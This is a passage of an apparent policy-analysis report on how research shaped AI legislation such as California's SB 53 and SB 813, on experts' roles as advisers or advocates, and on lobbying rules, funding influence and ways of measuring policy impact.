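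The committee's staff find a likely reason in a letter that the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups wrote to oppose another bill. The groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures or professional rules for auditors. They have an interest in saying so, but a legislature can hardly require companies to hire auditors if nobody can say who is qualified.

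In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed a bill that largely copies SB 53 but also requires an annual independent audit. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported it. Researchers who had argued for audits in Sacramento would have counted the SB 53 amendment as a loss in 2025 and might have to revise that judgment a year later.

The report's contribution to SB 53 is harder to determine than the table suggests. Wiener had already put safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the public computing cluster in SB 1047 before the governor appointed his experts, so the experts can't have originated those provisions. Bommasani and colleagues also mention bills in New York and Illinois with similar transparency duties.

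Their main contribution was probably to make those provisions easier for Newsom to accept. He had vetoed Wiener's first attempt partly for lack of evidence, and his own advisers had since reviewed the evidence and reached overlapping conclusions. He may instead have signed SB 53 because it was a weaker bill. It required no audits and created no new liability for serious harm, so companies had less reason to fight it and Newsom had less reason to veto it. Both explanations fit the dates, and no public evidence shows whether he would have signed the same bill without the report.

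### Regulatory markets and SB 813

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, had worked for years on a problem close to California's difficulty with auditors. She introduced the idea of regulatory markets in a 2017 book and applied it to AI in a December 2019 preprint with Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic. They revised the preprint as Hadfield and Clark (2023), *Regulatory Markets*, and a law journal published the full article as Hadfield and Clark (2026), *Regulatory Markets*.

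They see two weaknesses in existing approaches. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI at the speed at which it changes. Industry has the skill, but if companies write the rules, nobody whom voters can remove decides how much risk is acceptable. Their scheme splits the job:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses private regulators that can demonstrate they achieve this outcome.
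3. It requires companies to buy the services of one of them.
4. The private regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, while the government audits them against the outcome.

A private regulator for banks, for example, might build software that samples a bank's transactions and checks how the bank's AI systems handled them. Hadfield and Clark doubt that the public sector would ever build such tools. A company free to choose its regulator may choose a lenient one, so the scheme depends heavily on the government's audits in the fourth step.

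Documents do link this proposal to California's SB 813. The bill's sponsor was Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit. Fathom's *Response to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, which gives feedback on the March 2025 draft report, names Hadfield and Clark's paper as an inspiration and mentions that Fathom has already sponsored a bill.

In their 2023 abstract, Hadfield and Clark propose that governments make companies purchase "regulatory services from a private regulator". Freedman uses the same six words to explain regulatory markets in *How Fathom's Research Led Us to Propose Multistakeholder Regulatory Organizations*.

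Hadfield also advocated for the bill herself. She and Andrew Freedman of Fathom discussed it on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, and the episode page, *Private Governance*, presents SB 813 as their proposal. According to Content Engine's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*, Hadfield, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed an open letter supporting the bill.

The paper wasn't Fathom's only source. Freedman also credits the American railway companies, which created time zones in 1883, 35 years before the federal government made them law. He credits the engineers' body that maintains the internet's technical standards as well. Fathom's polls found that 65% of voters would trust a coalition of companies, scholars and policy experts to set guardrails for AI, compared with 45% for the federal government. Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach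 to AI safety* cites another model, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. These precedents explain the interest in private governance generally, but the idea of licensed private regulators that compete with each other comes from Hadfield and Clark.

The bill changed a great deal on its way to the governor.

| | Hadfield and Clark's proposal | SB 813 in spring 2025 | SB 813 as signed |
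|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | No |
| Who sets the safety goals? | The government | Mostly the private bodies, under a state licence | Nobody sets binding goals. A state agency sets criteria for choosing assessors |
| What does a company gain? | It meets a legal duty | A defence against some negligence claims | A court may consider the audit as evidence |
| Who oversees the private bodies? | The government licenses and audits them | The attorney general designates them | The state agency designates them and can suspend them |

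Fathom had dropped the compulsory part before there was a bill, and the first version offered companies an incentive instead. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a company certified by one of the new private bodies would have had an affirmative defence. If someone sued it for negligence over an injury or damaged property, it could point to the certificate and might defeat the claim.

A Senate committee approved this version 10–0 in April 2025, but the bill stalled that year. In October, Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom would return with a different kind of legal protection. The January 2026 version added a state commission on AI standards, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). By June, the bill gave the commission seven members and two levels of standards to write. The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about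 health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

The law that Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not create a commission. It requires a state agency to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" by the start of 2028, covering their expertise, methods and conflicts of interest. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. A verification organization may charge the company it audits, but the fee can't depend on the result. No company has to hire one. If a company does, and someone later sues it, the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

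(GovBuddy's own summary, on the same page, still describes the commission. Anyone checking whether a law contains a researcher's idea should read the law.)

*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, quotes McNerney saying that SB 813 codifies a main recommendation of the governor's experts. That description is generous. Fathom had sponsored the bill before commenting on the experts' draft report, so the bill can't have come from their final report, though the report may have won it some votes. The experts also recommended third-party evaluation, but SB 813 doesn't require anyone to undergo it.

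The law keeps only one of the 2019 proposal's four steps, the licensing of private assessors, and in a milder form. Because it neither requires companies to hire an assessor nor offers them a strong legal reward for doing so, few may bother, and Hadfield and Clark's competition to build better tools needs paying customers. In 2025 Fathom described a company's ability to leave one private body for a rival with lighter standards as an advantage. With no outcome set by the government, it is hard to see what would stop those standards from falling.

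Still, the law addresses the complaint that nobody can say who is a qualified auditor. If California later makes audits compulsory, it will have a list of auditors to do them. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a federal discussion draft of June 2026 would require large developers to retain a licensed verification organisation and undergo checks twice a year. This combination of licensing and compulsory checks would be much closer to what Hadfield and Clark proposed.

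### How the three cases compare

| | Chip location | California report | Regulatory markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 16 months from the first think-tank reports to a bill, and nearly three years to the final defence package | About three months from final report to law, and a year from the veto | Six years and nine months from preprint to law |
| Who carried the idea | Several think tanks, a campaign group and members of both parties | The governor's own experts and a senator with an earlier bill | A nonprofit sponsor, with the scholar's help |
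| What was lost | The short deadline, and probably any duty to use a technical method | Audits, protection for evaluators, openness about data | Compulsory purchase, public safety goals, the defence against lawsuits |
| Part played by academic publication | Little that is visible | A synthesis of existing research, with the authors' reputations behind it | The idea itself, through a preprint |

The California experts were fastest because a governor had asked for their advice and a senator had a bill ready to put it in. Hadfield and Clark had neither in 2019. They had to wait for ChatGPT, for the failure of SB 1047 and for an organisation willing to turn 40-odd pages of legal theory into a bill a legislator could introduce. Green-Lowe thinks the field neglects that last role.

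Peer review did not affect the timing of any of these cases. The journal version of *Regulatory Markets* appeared in the winter of 2026, roughly a year after Fathom's bill. Academic standing did seem to matter, since Newsom chose university leaders to advise him and Fathom advertised its list of professors. But legislators and their staff could read the 2019 preprint for free, and journal acceptance apparently never came up.

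Both California bills lost mostly the provisions that would have let an outsider judge a company or changed what happened to the company in court. Duties to publish and report survived more easily. A researcher who proposes a package might reasonably expect the same and decide beforehand whether the milder provisions are worth having alone. They probably were in SB 53, since incident reports are useful without audits. It is too early to tell for SB 813, because the agency has until 2028 just to write its criteria.

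All three ideas also succeeded, which makes the route look easier than it is. A fourth idea had similar advantages but made no progress. In July 2023, Hadfield, Cuéllar and the publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register of the most advanced AI models. Hadfield (2026) explains in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that developers would confidentially tell the government how much computing power and data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew of. Businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so the buyers would do much of the enforcement, and the government could halt a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

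The proposal was short, cheap and specific, and a year later one of its three authors was advising the governor of California. Yet the California report's eight principles don't include a register, and SB 53 doesn't create one. Hadfield writes that the United States still has no registration scheme specifically for AI. Perhaps California was the wrong government to ask for a national register, or perhaps the idea lacked an organization like Fathom to promote it.

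## Advice, advocacy and funding

Hadfield campaigned openly for a bill based on her own idea, so legislators could tell that she was no longer just explaining it. It can be hard to tell whether other experts are advising or campaigning, or to find out who is paying for their work.

### Pielke's roles

The usual vocabulary for experts' roles in policy comes from *The Honest Broker*, a 2007 book by the American political scientist Roger Pielke. *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke's online introduction to the book, describes four roles. A pure scientist publishes findings and stays out of the decision, though Pielke doubts that anyone with a grant can do this. A science arbiter answers a decision-maker's factual questions. An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. An honest broker sets out the options, sometimes adding new ones, and leaves the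 choice to the decision-maker, as a travel website lists flights without telling anyone where to go.

In the closing chapter of his book, Pielke (2007) gives issue advocates "a noble role in any democracy". He does object to stealth advocacy, in which experts claim to be reporting the science while arguing for a policy they prefer.

Pielke thinks an expert's proper role depends on the dispute. If people in an auditorium hear that a tornado is coming, they all want to survive, so a science arbiter who knows where it will hit can largely settle what they should do. If the same people had to decide whether to allow abortion in their town, no new fact would bring the two sides together. When values conflict like this and the facts are also uncertain, Pielke thinks experts should either advocate openly or act as honest brokers. He adds that one person can rarely be an honest broker, because everyone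 has biases, and that committees do it better. A broker isn't needed if advocacy groups together already cover the full range of options.

### Should frontier models need outside audits?

In a hypothetical study, a team has outside testers examine 20 frontier models and compares their findings with the developers' safety reports. For eight models, the testers find a serious fault that the developer's report left out. If a state legislature were considering a bill to require outside audits, a pure scientist would publish the study and ignore the bill.

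A science arbiter would wait for a question, such as whether outside testers find anything that companies miss, and reply:

> The answer is yes for 8 of the 20 models we studied. We don't know whether the rate would be the same if the law required audits, because these developers volunteered.

An honest broker would write about the choice:

> The legislature has at least four options. It could leave audits voluntary. It could make developers say whether they used an outside evaluator, as California does for large developers. It could require a private audit every year. That would probably catch more faults, but there may be too few qualified auditors. Or it could have a state agency do the audits, which would need money and staff.

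An issue advocate would choose:

> The legislature should require an independent audit every year. In 8 of 20 models, outside testers found serious faults that the developers had not mentioned. We think that is too many to rely on voluntary promises, even though audits will delay some releases.

A stealth advocate would write:

> The science is clear: frontier models need independent audits.

The study shows only that the testers found faults. Whether finding them is worth the delay is a value judgement, which the stealth advocate presents as a research finding. The open advocate makes the same recommendation but lets legislators distinguish the evidence from the team's opinion.

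### Can anyone be an honest broker?

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, reviewed Pielke's book in American Scientist (2008) and argued that collecting and classifying information already involves values. In the audit study, for example, someone had to decide which faults were "serious". The count of eight models might fall to one if the team included only faults that could help to cause mass deaths, or rise to 15 if it also included biased advice about hiring. The honest broker's list leaves out a pause in development and reliance on existing liability law, so campaigners on both sides could call it slanted.

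Jasanoff also thought that experts sometimes serve the public better by narrowing the choice. In Britain, the 1984 Warnock report proposed banning experiments on embryos after 14 days, a limit that people with very different moral views could accept. She wanted experts to be honest brokers of scientific alternatives and to disclose what they don't know.

In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, another reviewer, Bruce Smith, more bluntly called an adviser with no interests or values "a unicorn". At a 2003 conference in Washington, he had asked two staff directors of a congressional science committee, a Republican and a Democrat, whom they would turn to first for scientific advice. Both chose their favourite lobbyist. They said lobbyists answer quickly, know what Congress needs and have to be accurate, or their reputations suffer.

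These objections make it unlikely that any adviser is neutral, but some documents are much more slanted than others. If the audit team publishes its definition of "serious", a critic can count the faults again, and a broker who forgot an option can add it.

Pielke's list leaves out the thoughtful partisan, who admits to taking a side but looks for steps that opponents could accept. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) revives this idea from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. Dotson's example is an institute in Massachusetts that helps companies find affordable substitutes for toxic chemicals, instead of spending years proving that each chemical deserves a ban. A thoughtful partisan for AI audits might work out how to make an audit cheap enough for a small developer. Dotson concedes that this approach usually produces small changes, which may not satisfy someone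 who expects a catastrophe soon.

Nobody seems to have measured how common stealth advocacy is in AI policy. Bienzeisler (2025), in *Of Issue Advocates and Honest Brokers*, surveyed 379 American and German scientists who had published on COVID-19. He showed each one of three research findings, which differed on matters such as whether the virus was now endemic, and asked how important it was to communicate policy advice based on it. Scientists who advise selectively would rate this as more important when the finding suited their own policy preferences, but the respondents overwhelmingly did not. However, only 6% of the Americans and 9% of the Germans he approached took part, and they may have described their own conduct too favourably.

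Outsiders can also easily mislabel people. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* treats civil society groups as honest brokers because their comments cite many kinds of sources, but a campaign group can do that while arguing for a single option.

### What counts as lobbying

The difference between research and advocacy matters to American charities because tax law limits how much they can lobby. Direct lobbying means giving a legislator or legislative staff a view on specific legislation, including proposals not yet introduced. Grassroots lobbying means giving the public such a view and urging people to act on it, for example by phoning their senator.

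| What a US charity does | Lobbying under tax law? |
|---|---|
| Explains to a Senate aide how safety tests work, without a view on any bill | No |
| Asks the aide to add a sentence to a draft bill | Yes, direct |
| Asks newsletter readers to phone their senators about the bill | Yes, grassroots |
| Publishes a full and fair study that concludes in favour of the bill | Usually not, if it goes to people on all sides and doesn't urge them to contact legislators |
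| Testifies at a committee's written request | Usually not |
| Comments on an agency's draft rule | No, because a rule isn't legislation |

If a research team sends the same sentence to an agency as a comment and to a legislative committee as a proposed amendment, only the amendment counts as lobbying.

By default, lobbying may not be a "substantial part" of a charity's work, which is a vague standard. Most charities can instead choose a spending limit under section 501(h) of the tax code. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 they spend on their charitable work in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, and it is capped at $1 million. They can spend at most a quarter of the limit on grassroots lobbying. A think tank that spends $4 million a year could spend $350,000 on lobbying, including up to $87,500 on grassroots lobbying. The $350,000 would pay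 for a couple of full-time staff, so many research groups could probably lobby more than they do.

Funding may further limit how much a think tank can lobby. A private foundation can't earmark a grant for lobbying, and many grant agreements forbid spending any of the money on it. A think tank that depends on such grants needs other money before it can ask legislators to amend a bill.

These rules encourage organisations to write two documents, a report with the full analysis and a short memo on the bill, and to record the memo's cost as lobbying. Staff who work on both must track their hours. Some groups set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby without limit but whose donors get no tax deduction. The Center for AI Safety, for example, does research as a charity and campaigns through its Action Fund. A separate law requires some organisations to register their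 lobbyists and can also cover contacts with senior officials about agency rules.

No American charity may support or oppose a candidate for office, whatever its budget.

Britain has no comparable spending formula. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, lets a charity campaign for a new law that would further its charitable purpose. But a charity can't exist for a political purpose, make political activity its only continuing work or support a party. Educational charities also have to leave people free to reach their own conclusions. In 2018, the Commission considered a Brexit report by the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, too political and told the institute to take it down. A British AI charity can recommend audits, but it should also present the evidence against them.

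### Who pays

Much of the money for research on AI risk comes from philanthropists who already worry about it. The largest funder is probably Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It gave CSET $55 million to start work in 2019 and paid for the Horizon fellows in Congress. Politico reported in December 2023 that it had also given RAND more than $15 million that year, and that RAND staff had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics saw a funder's worries turning into government policy. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped and said this was part of its job as an adviser to policymakers.

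A funder can influence a field by choosing who gets paid to write reports, even if it never edits one. The donors who turned down Green-Lowe's Center for AI Policy may have had good reasons, but when a few foundations supply most of the money, their mistakes are hard for others to correct.

AI companies have a more obvious interest in the results. In December 2025, WIRED reported that the economist Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI after writing to colleagues that its economic research team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that it had appointed a chief economist and widened the scope of the team's research.

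Governments have no product to sell, but their priorities change with elections. In March 2025, WIRED reported that the US standards agency had sent new instructions to outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. The agency had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", with the stated aims of human flourishing and economic competitiveness. A team that depended on this partnership would have had to change its subject or leave.

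The simplest safeguard is disclosure, which lets readers discount a finding but doesn't make it more accurate. An agreement on editorial independence goes further, for example by letting the funder comment on a draft but not change its conclusions or delay publication. Limits on the share of a budget that one donor can provide reduce the temptation to please that donor. A think tank would probably close if it lost a donor who provides 60% of its budget, but it could survive losing one who provides 15%.

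A company that controls access to its models has power over researchers even if it pays them nothing. METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. But METR disclosed that OpenAI's staff had to approve what it published about one model.

### The companies' share of research

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research on generative AI from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided the credit among those institutions.

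| | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on generative AI | 1,527 | 3,578 |
| Citations | 119,845 | 78,858 |
| Average citations per paper | 78 | 22 |
| Papers on safety and reliability | 16% | 12% |
| Papers on high-risk uses and harms | 4% | 6% |

The companies produced 30% of the papers but received 60% of the citations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety and reliability work than any of the universities, but only Google DeepMind also had more safety papers.

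The companies' safety research was mostly about training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Strauss and colleagues found far less research on what happens after release. After dividing credit among contributors, they counted six company papers on persuasion, flattery and similar effects on users, and nine on medical settings. Universities devoted only a slightly larger share of their output to these topics. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk, but they didn't test either explanation.

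The sample also leaves out think tanks, nonprofits and all foreign universities, and most of what Strauss and colleagues count as governance research is technical, so it can't show who writes the policy papers that officials read. They found the high-risk topics by searching titles and abstracts for keywords, so they will have missed papers that used other words. They also missed an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, and including it would have made the companies look even more dominant. They describe a collection of 9,439 papers, but their table lists 8,261 under "all generative AI". The difference is exactly the number of safety papers, 1,178, so they may have counted those papers twice or mislabelled the row.

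The gap they describe still matters for audits, because an outside auditor who sees only laboratory tests can't say much about how a model behaves with millions of users. Only the developer has records of that use. Strauss and colleagues propose that companies give outsiders privacy-protected data in tiers, with samples for academics and deeper access for accredited auditors, in return for some protection from lawsuits. They name their funders, three American foundations, on the first page.

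### Election money and legal pressure

AI companies and their backers also started to spend heavily on American elections, mostly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) describes the two main networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants national rules for AI instead of state ones. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to support candidates who favour regulation. Meta started its own super PAC, partly to counter state regulation.

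According to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), Leading the Future had received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, and $100 million tied to a venture capital firm with a large stake in OpenAI. The other side had received $20 million from Anthropic and millions more from undisclosed donors. Both companies stress that they are independent of these groups. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later reported that Public First's fundraising arm had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

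The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's AI safety law. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost his primary for Congress in June 2026. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

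In November, 41 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, with two further races still undecided. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53. Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and some don't share its aims. For example, it spent over $2 million on Florida's new governor, Byron Donalds, who then came out in favour of state AI rules.

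This money makes independent research harder to recognise. A think tank that recommends audits now agrees with candidates whom Anthropic's donations helped to elect, and one that prefers a light national law agrees with candidates whom OpenAI's president helped. Opponents can use that agreement to question either think tank's independence, even if it has never taken company money.

AI policy groups have come under legal pressure too. In October 2025, Nathan Calvin of Encode, a small nonprofit that had supported SB 53, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI. The company wanted his private messages about the bill, among other things. Encode had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and OpenAI said it was trying to find out whether Musk had funded the group. Encode said Musk had not. NBC News found that at least seven nonprofits critical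 of OpenAI had received subpoenas. A company in a lawsuit may have good reasons to ask who is backing its opponents, but dealing with a subpoena can take up weeks of a small group's time.

### Research that only one party reads

Researchers who avoid taking sides may still have readers on only one side. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* summarises a 2025 paper in *Science* by Alexander Furnas, Timothy LaPira and Dashun Wang, who examined the research cited by US congressional committees and think tanks. Only 5% of the papers were cited by both political sides.

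The figure probably exaggerates the division somewhat. A paper that only one document cites can't count as having readers on both sides, and most research gets few citations in policy documents. The study also wasn't about AI, where support for a proposal can cross party lines, as it did for the Chip Security Act. But a researcher who sees a paper cited in five reports should check whether the reports all come from the same side. If they do, the next briefing should probably go to the other party's staff.

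### Should groups say what they fear?

Some organisations that work on AI because they fear a catastrophe present themselves as general experts on technology or national security. Green-Lowe thinks this fails even when officials believe it, because Washington is full of security experts and officials have no particular reason to call that organisation in an AI emergency. He also thinks officials who see through it learn that the organisation misrepresents itself and does so badly. ControlAI got British lawmakers to sign a statement that mentions extinction, which offers some support for being open about the fear of catastrophe.

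Groups with other concerns sometimes state their aims openly. Data & Society, a New York research institute, says it wants "more justice-oriented policy instruments". An official who dislikes that aim can take it into account and still use the institute's data.

A small group might reasonably keep a low profile, because a label can lead people to dismiss its work before they look at the evidence. One of Leading the Future's advertisements claimed that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive, were backing Bores. Popular Information's *The AI industry's $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* calls this inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement concerned with AI safety, and Bankman-Fried had funded effective altruist groups before his arrest. In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked the US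 attorney general to look into whether GovAI, as a British organisation, should have registered as a foreign agent.

Many organisations also have no single motive to declare. One analyst may support chip controls because they worry about the Chinese military, and a colleague because they worry about a possible AI takeover, and their joint report can be sound on both grounds. Opening with the reason the listener already accepts isn't deceptive, and it is roughly what Dotson's thoughtful partisan would do.

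Hiding the other reason is a problem when the recommendation depends on it. Officials can judge a duty to report hacking incidents without knowing what its proposers think about extinction. But a proposal to halt the training of large models is justified only if the danger is very large, so the team should say what catastrophe it fears and how likely it thinks that is. It should disclose its funders in either case, since a journalist or an opponent can usually find them. If the team behind the audit study worries about an AI takeover, it can say so in one sentence of its memo, and the legislature can still check the eight faults for itself.

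## Judging whether the work succeeded

Openness about funding and motives helps a legislator decide whether to trust a study. The study's funders and most researchers also want to know whether it changed anything.

Universities normally judge researchers by whether their papers passed peer review, how often other scholars cite those papers, which journals published them and which posts the researchers have won. All four are poor guides to a paper's effect on policy.

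Peer reviewers check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence, but not whether an official could use them. Academic citations record interest among scholars, which rarely extends to governments. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier counts covering all subjects. Of about 11.3 million papers published between 2000 and 2014, only 0.32% were cited in the policy documents tracked by the data company Altmetric. For 12.3 million papers from 2012 to 2018, the share was 1.12%.

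Journal editors look for novelty, which matters little to an official. Hadfield and Clark's proposal appeared in a California bill before it appeared in a journal. Universities award professorships mostly for publications. A government post is closer to the goal of shaping policy, because the researcher can then take part in decisions, but ministers also appoint people who already agree with them.

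### From output to a change in risk

A piece of work is better judged by how far it got. Suppose a think tank recommends a state law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents to an agency within 15 days. Its work could pass through six stages.

| Stage | What people could observe | How the think tank could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Reports, briefs, comments and events | Split one study into four short papers |
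| Reach | Downloads, meetings and news coverage | Count everyone on its mailing list as a reader |
| Uptake | A citation in an official document, a question at a hearing, a clause in a bill | Claim a clause that was already in the draft |
| Adoption | The law passes, or a developer changes its own policy | Support only bills that were going to pass anyway |
| Enforcement | The agency hires staff, receives reports and fines developers that don't comply | Count the reports received, whether or not anyone reads them |
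| Change in risk | Fewer or less serious incidents, or a lower estimated chance of a disaster | Choose assumptions that make the law look effective |

Work can skip a stage. For example, an official might change their mind after a phone call and never cite anything. The numbers also become harder to interpret further down the table. If the agency receives 40 incident reports in the first year and 80 in the second, the increase could be because AI became more dangerous or because developers became more honest.

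Change in risk matters most and is the hardest to observe, especially for rare disasters. GovAI highlights a December 2025 estimate by its researcher Luca Righetti of how AI could affect bioterrorism. He assumed that AI would help many more science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and help them plan an attack. The annual chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, which he equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Experts and forecasters who reviewed his report gave similar middle estimates, but with high uncertainty.

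Suppose a law brought the risk back down to 0.15%. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be about 98.5% with the law and 90.4% without it, so ten years without one would be very weak evidence that the law worked. Anyone who claims to have reduced this kind of risk is relying on a model of it, which readers should ask to see.

### What three organisations claimed for 2025

IAPS, GovAI and the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), an independent legal research group, each published an account of their year. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the most detail on legal advice. All the claims below are self-reported.

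| Stage | Claim | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Output | IAPS published 8 major reports | Yes, though "major" is its own label |
| Output | LawAI produced more than 30 publications | Yes |
| Reach | IAPS appeared in over 40 media features | Yes, with a press search |
| Reach | LawAI's director spoke to a European Parliament committee | Yes, the Parliament has a recording |
| Reach | LawAI briefed congressional staff on a proposed ban on state AI laws | Only by asking the staff |
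| Reach | GovAI held closed meetings with experts | Hardly, because participants agreed not to reveal who said what |
| Uptake | GovAI's Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair for the EU's code of practice | The role, yes. His effect on the text would take drafts and interviews |
| Uptake | LawAI's director advised the European AI Office on the code's safety chapter | The role, yes. The advice itself, only with the Office's help |
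| Uptake | Two chip bills incorporated research by IAPS | Partly. The public documents make some contribution plausible |

The main claims go about as far as adoption. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU code, which counts as adoption, but many people helped write it. A report on 2025 could hardly cover enforcement, because the EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models were not due to start until the second half of 2026.

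In April 2025, LawAI sent the California expert group comments on definitions, whistleblowers, liability and insurance. LawAI says it recommended substantive changes and was satisfied with the final report, but it doesn't claim to have caused any of the changes. An outsider could compare the March draft, LawAI's comments and the June report line by line. If the changes matched LawAI's recommendations, the outsider would still need to check which of the 60-odd other submissions had asked for the same thing.

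Gradient Institute's *Impact Report 2025* uses a less careful measure, the share of the Australian government's AI guidelines for industry that the institute has "co-written or influenced". The government can easily confirm co-authorship, but influence could mean anything from drafting a chapter to attending a meeting. Separate percentages for the two would be much more informative.

Some figures in these reports measure popularity or size. LawAI received 6,089 applications for its fellowships in 2025, up from 638 the year before, and participants in its EU fellowship rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.6. These numbers suggest people want to enter the field and enjoy the programme. The $5.1 million LawAI spent in 2025 paid for fellows, conferences and advice to legislators as well as 30 publications, so the average of $170,000 per publication is a poor measure of efficiency.

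Training deserves a measure of its own, since a fellow may influence policy years later and somewhere else. LawAI reports that two of its former research scholars joined the European AI Office in 2025. GovAI reports that about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. (It gives the number of fellows in 2025 as 74 in one place and 81 in another, so even simple counts need a definition.)

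The 60% figure doesn't show how many fellows would have found such jobs without the fellowship. GovAI had 18,000 applications in 2025, so the people it chose would probably have been strong candidates anywhere. It could better estimate the fellowship's effect by also tracking applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 60% of fellows and 50% of near misses end up in the field, the fellowship may have raised the fellows' share by about ten percentage points. GovAI already has a database of its alumni's careers, so adding a few hundred near misses shouldn't be difficult if they agree to answer questions.

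### Citation counts

Suppose the incident-reporting law passed two years after the invented think tank published its report. The quickest way to look for influence is to count official documents that cite the report.

Overton, a database launched in 2019, searches policy documents for references to research and to other policy documents. Murat and colleagues examined about 17.5 million documents in it and found that only 7.7% cited scholarly work and 10.6% cited another policy document. The lack of a citation is therefore weak evidence that nobody used a report.

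Citations can also mislead. Overton counts think tank publications as policy documents, and think tanks are 1,244 of its 2,534 sources, though they supply only 6% of the documents. If a search for the incident report finds six citations, four may come from friendly think tanks, one from the think tank's own later brief and one from a legislative committee. Only the committee's citation shows that anyone in government used the report, and the committee may have cited it to disagree with it. Two think tanks that cited each other in every paper could both report growing "policy impact" even if no official read either of them.

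Averages create another opportunity for exaggeration. If a think tank has ten reports, one with 99 policy citations and nine with none, it can truthfully advertise an average of 9.9. Murat and colleagues use a geometric mean to reduce the effect of such extremes:

Average = exp((1/n) × Σ ln(R + 1)) − 1

In the study, R is the number of references in each of n documents. For the think tank's citations, the formula gives about 0.6 per report, which describes a typical report much better than the ordinary average does. Across Overton, the geometric mean is also much lower than the ordinary average, at 0.17 scholarly references per document compared with 1.36.

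The Overton database identifies research through Crossref, a registry used mainly by journals and publishers. arXiv registers its preprints elsewhere, so Overton may miss many of them. That would be a serious gap for AI policy, where preprints are common.

### Impact case studies

British universities submit case studies of their research's impact outside academia to the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that helps decide their funding. Each case study describes the research, what changed and the evidence connecting the two. Panels of academics and people from outside universities grade the change for its reach and significance. The case studies counted for 20% of the score in 2014 and 25% in 2021.

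If a British university had written the incident report, its case study might describe a seminar for committee staff, a clause in the bill and a letter from the bill's sponsor thanking the researchers. Such a case study is far more informative than a citation count, and the panel can contact the sponsor to check the account.

However, universities choose which case studies to submit and can leave out work that had no effect, so the case studies can't show how often this kind of work succeeds. The rules also required the university itself to have done research of a certain quality, which suits a single influential study better than an argument that a dozen organisations made over ten years. If Weiss was right that research mostly influences policy through that slower process, the assessment favours the less common kind of influence. Letters of thanks from politicians are also weak evidence,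 because they are easy to write.

### Surveys and coded legislation

An evaluator could also survey legislative staff before and after the think tank's briefings. A useful survey would test their knowledge by asking what the law currently requires after an AI incident, because answers about whether the briefing was helpful would mostly reflect politeness.

Coding legislation avoids relying on people's memories. The evaluator writes a rule, such as "the bill makes developers report incidents within 30 days", and two people separately mark every AI bill that meets it. They shouldn't know which legislators the think tank briefed, because that may bias their marking. The randomised trial with congressional offices combined surveys with this kind of coding.

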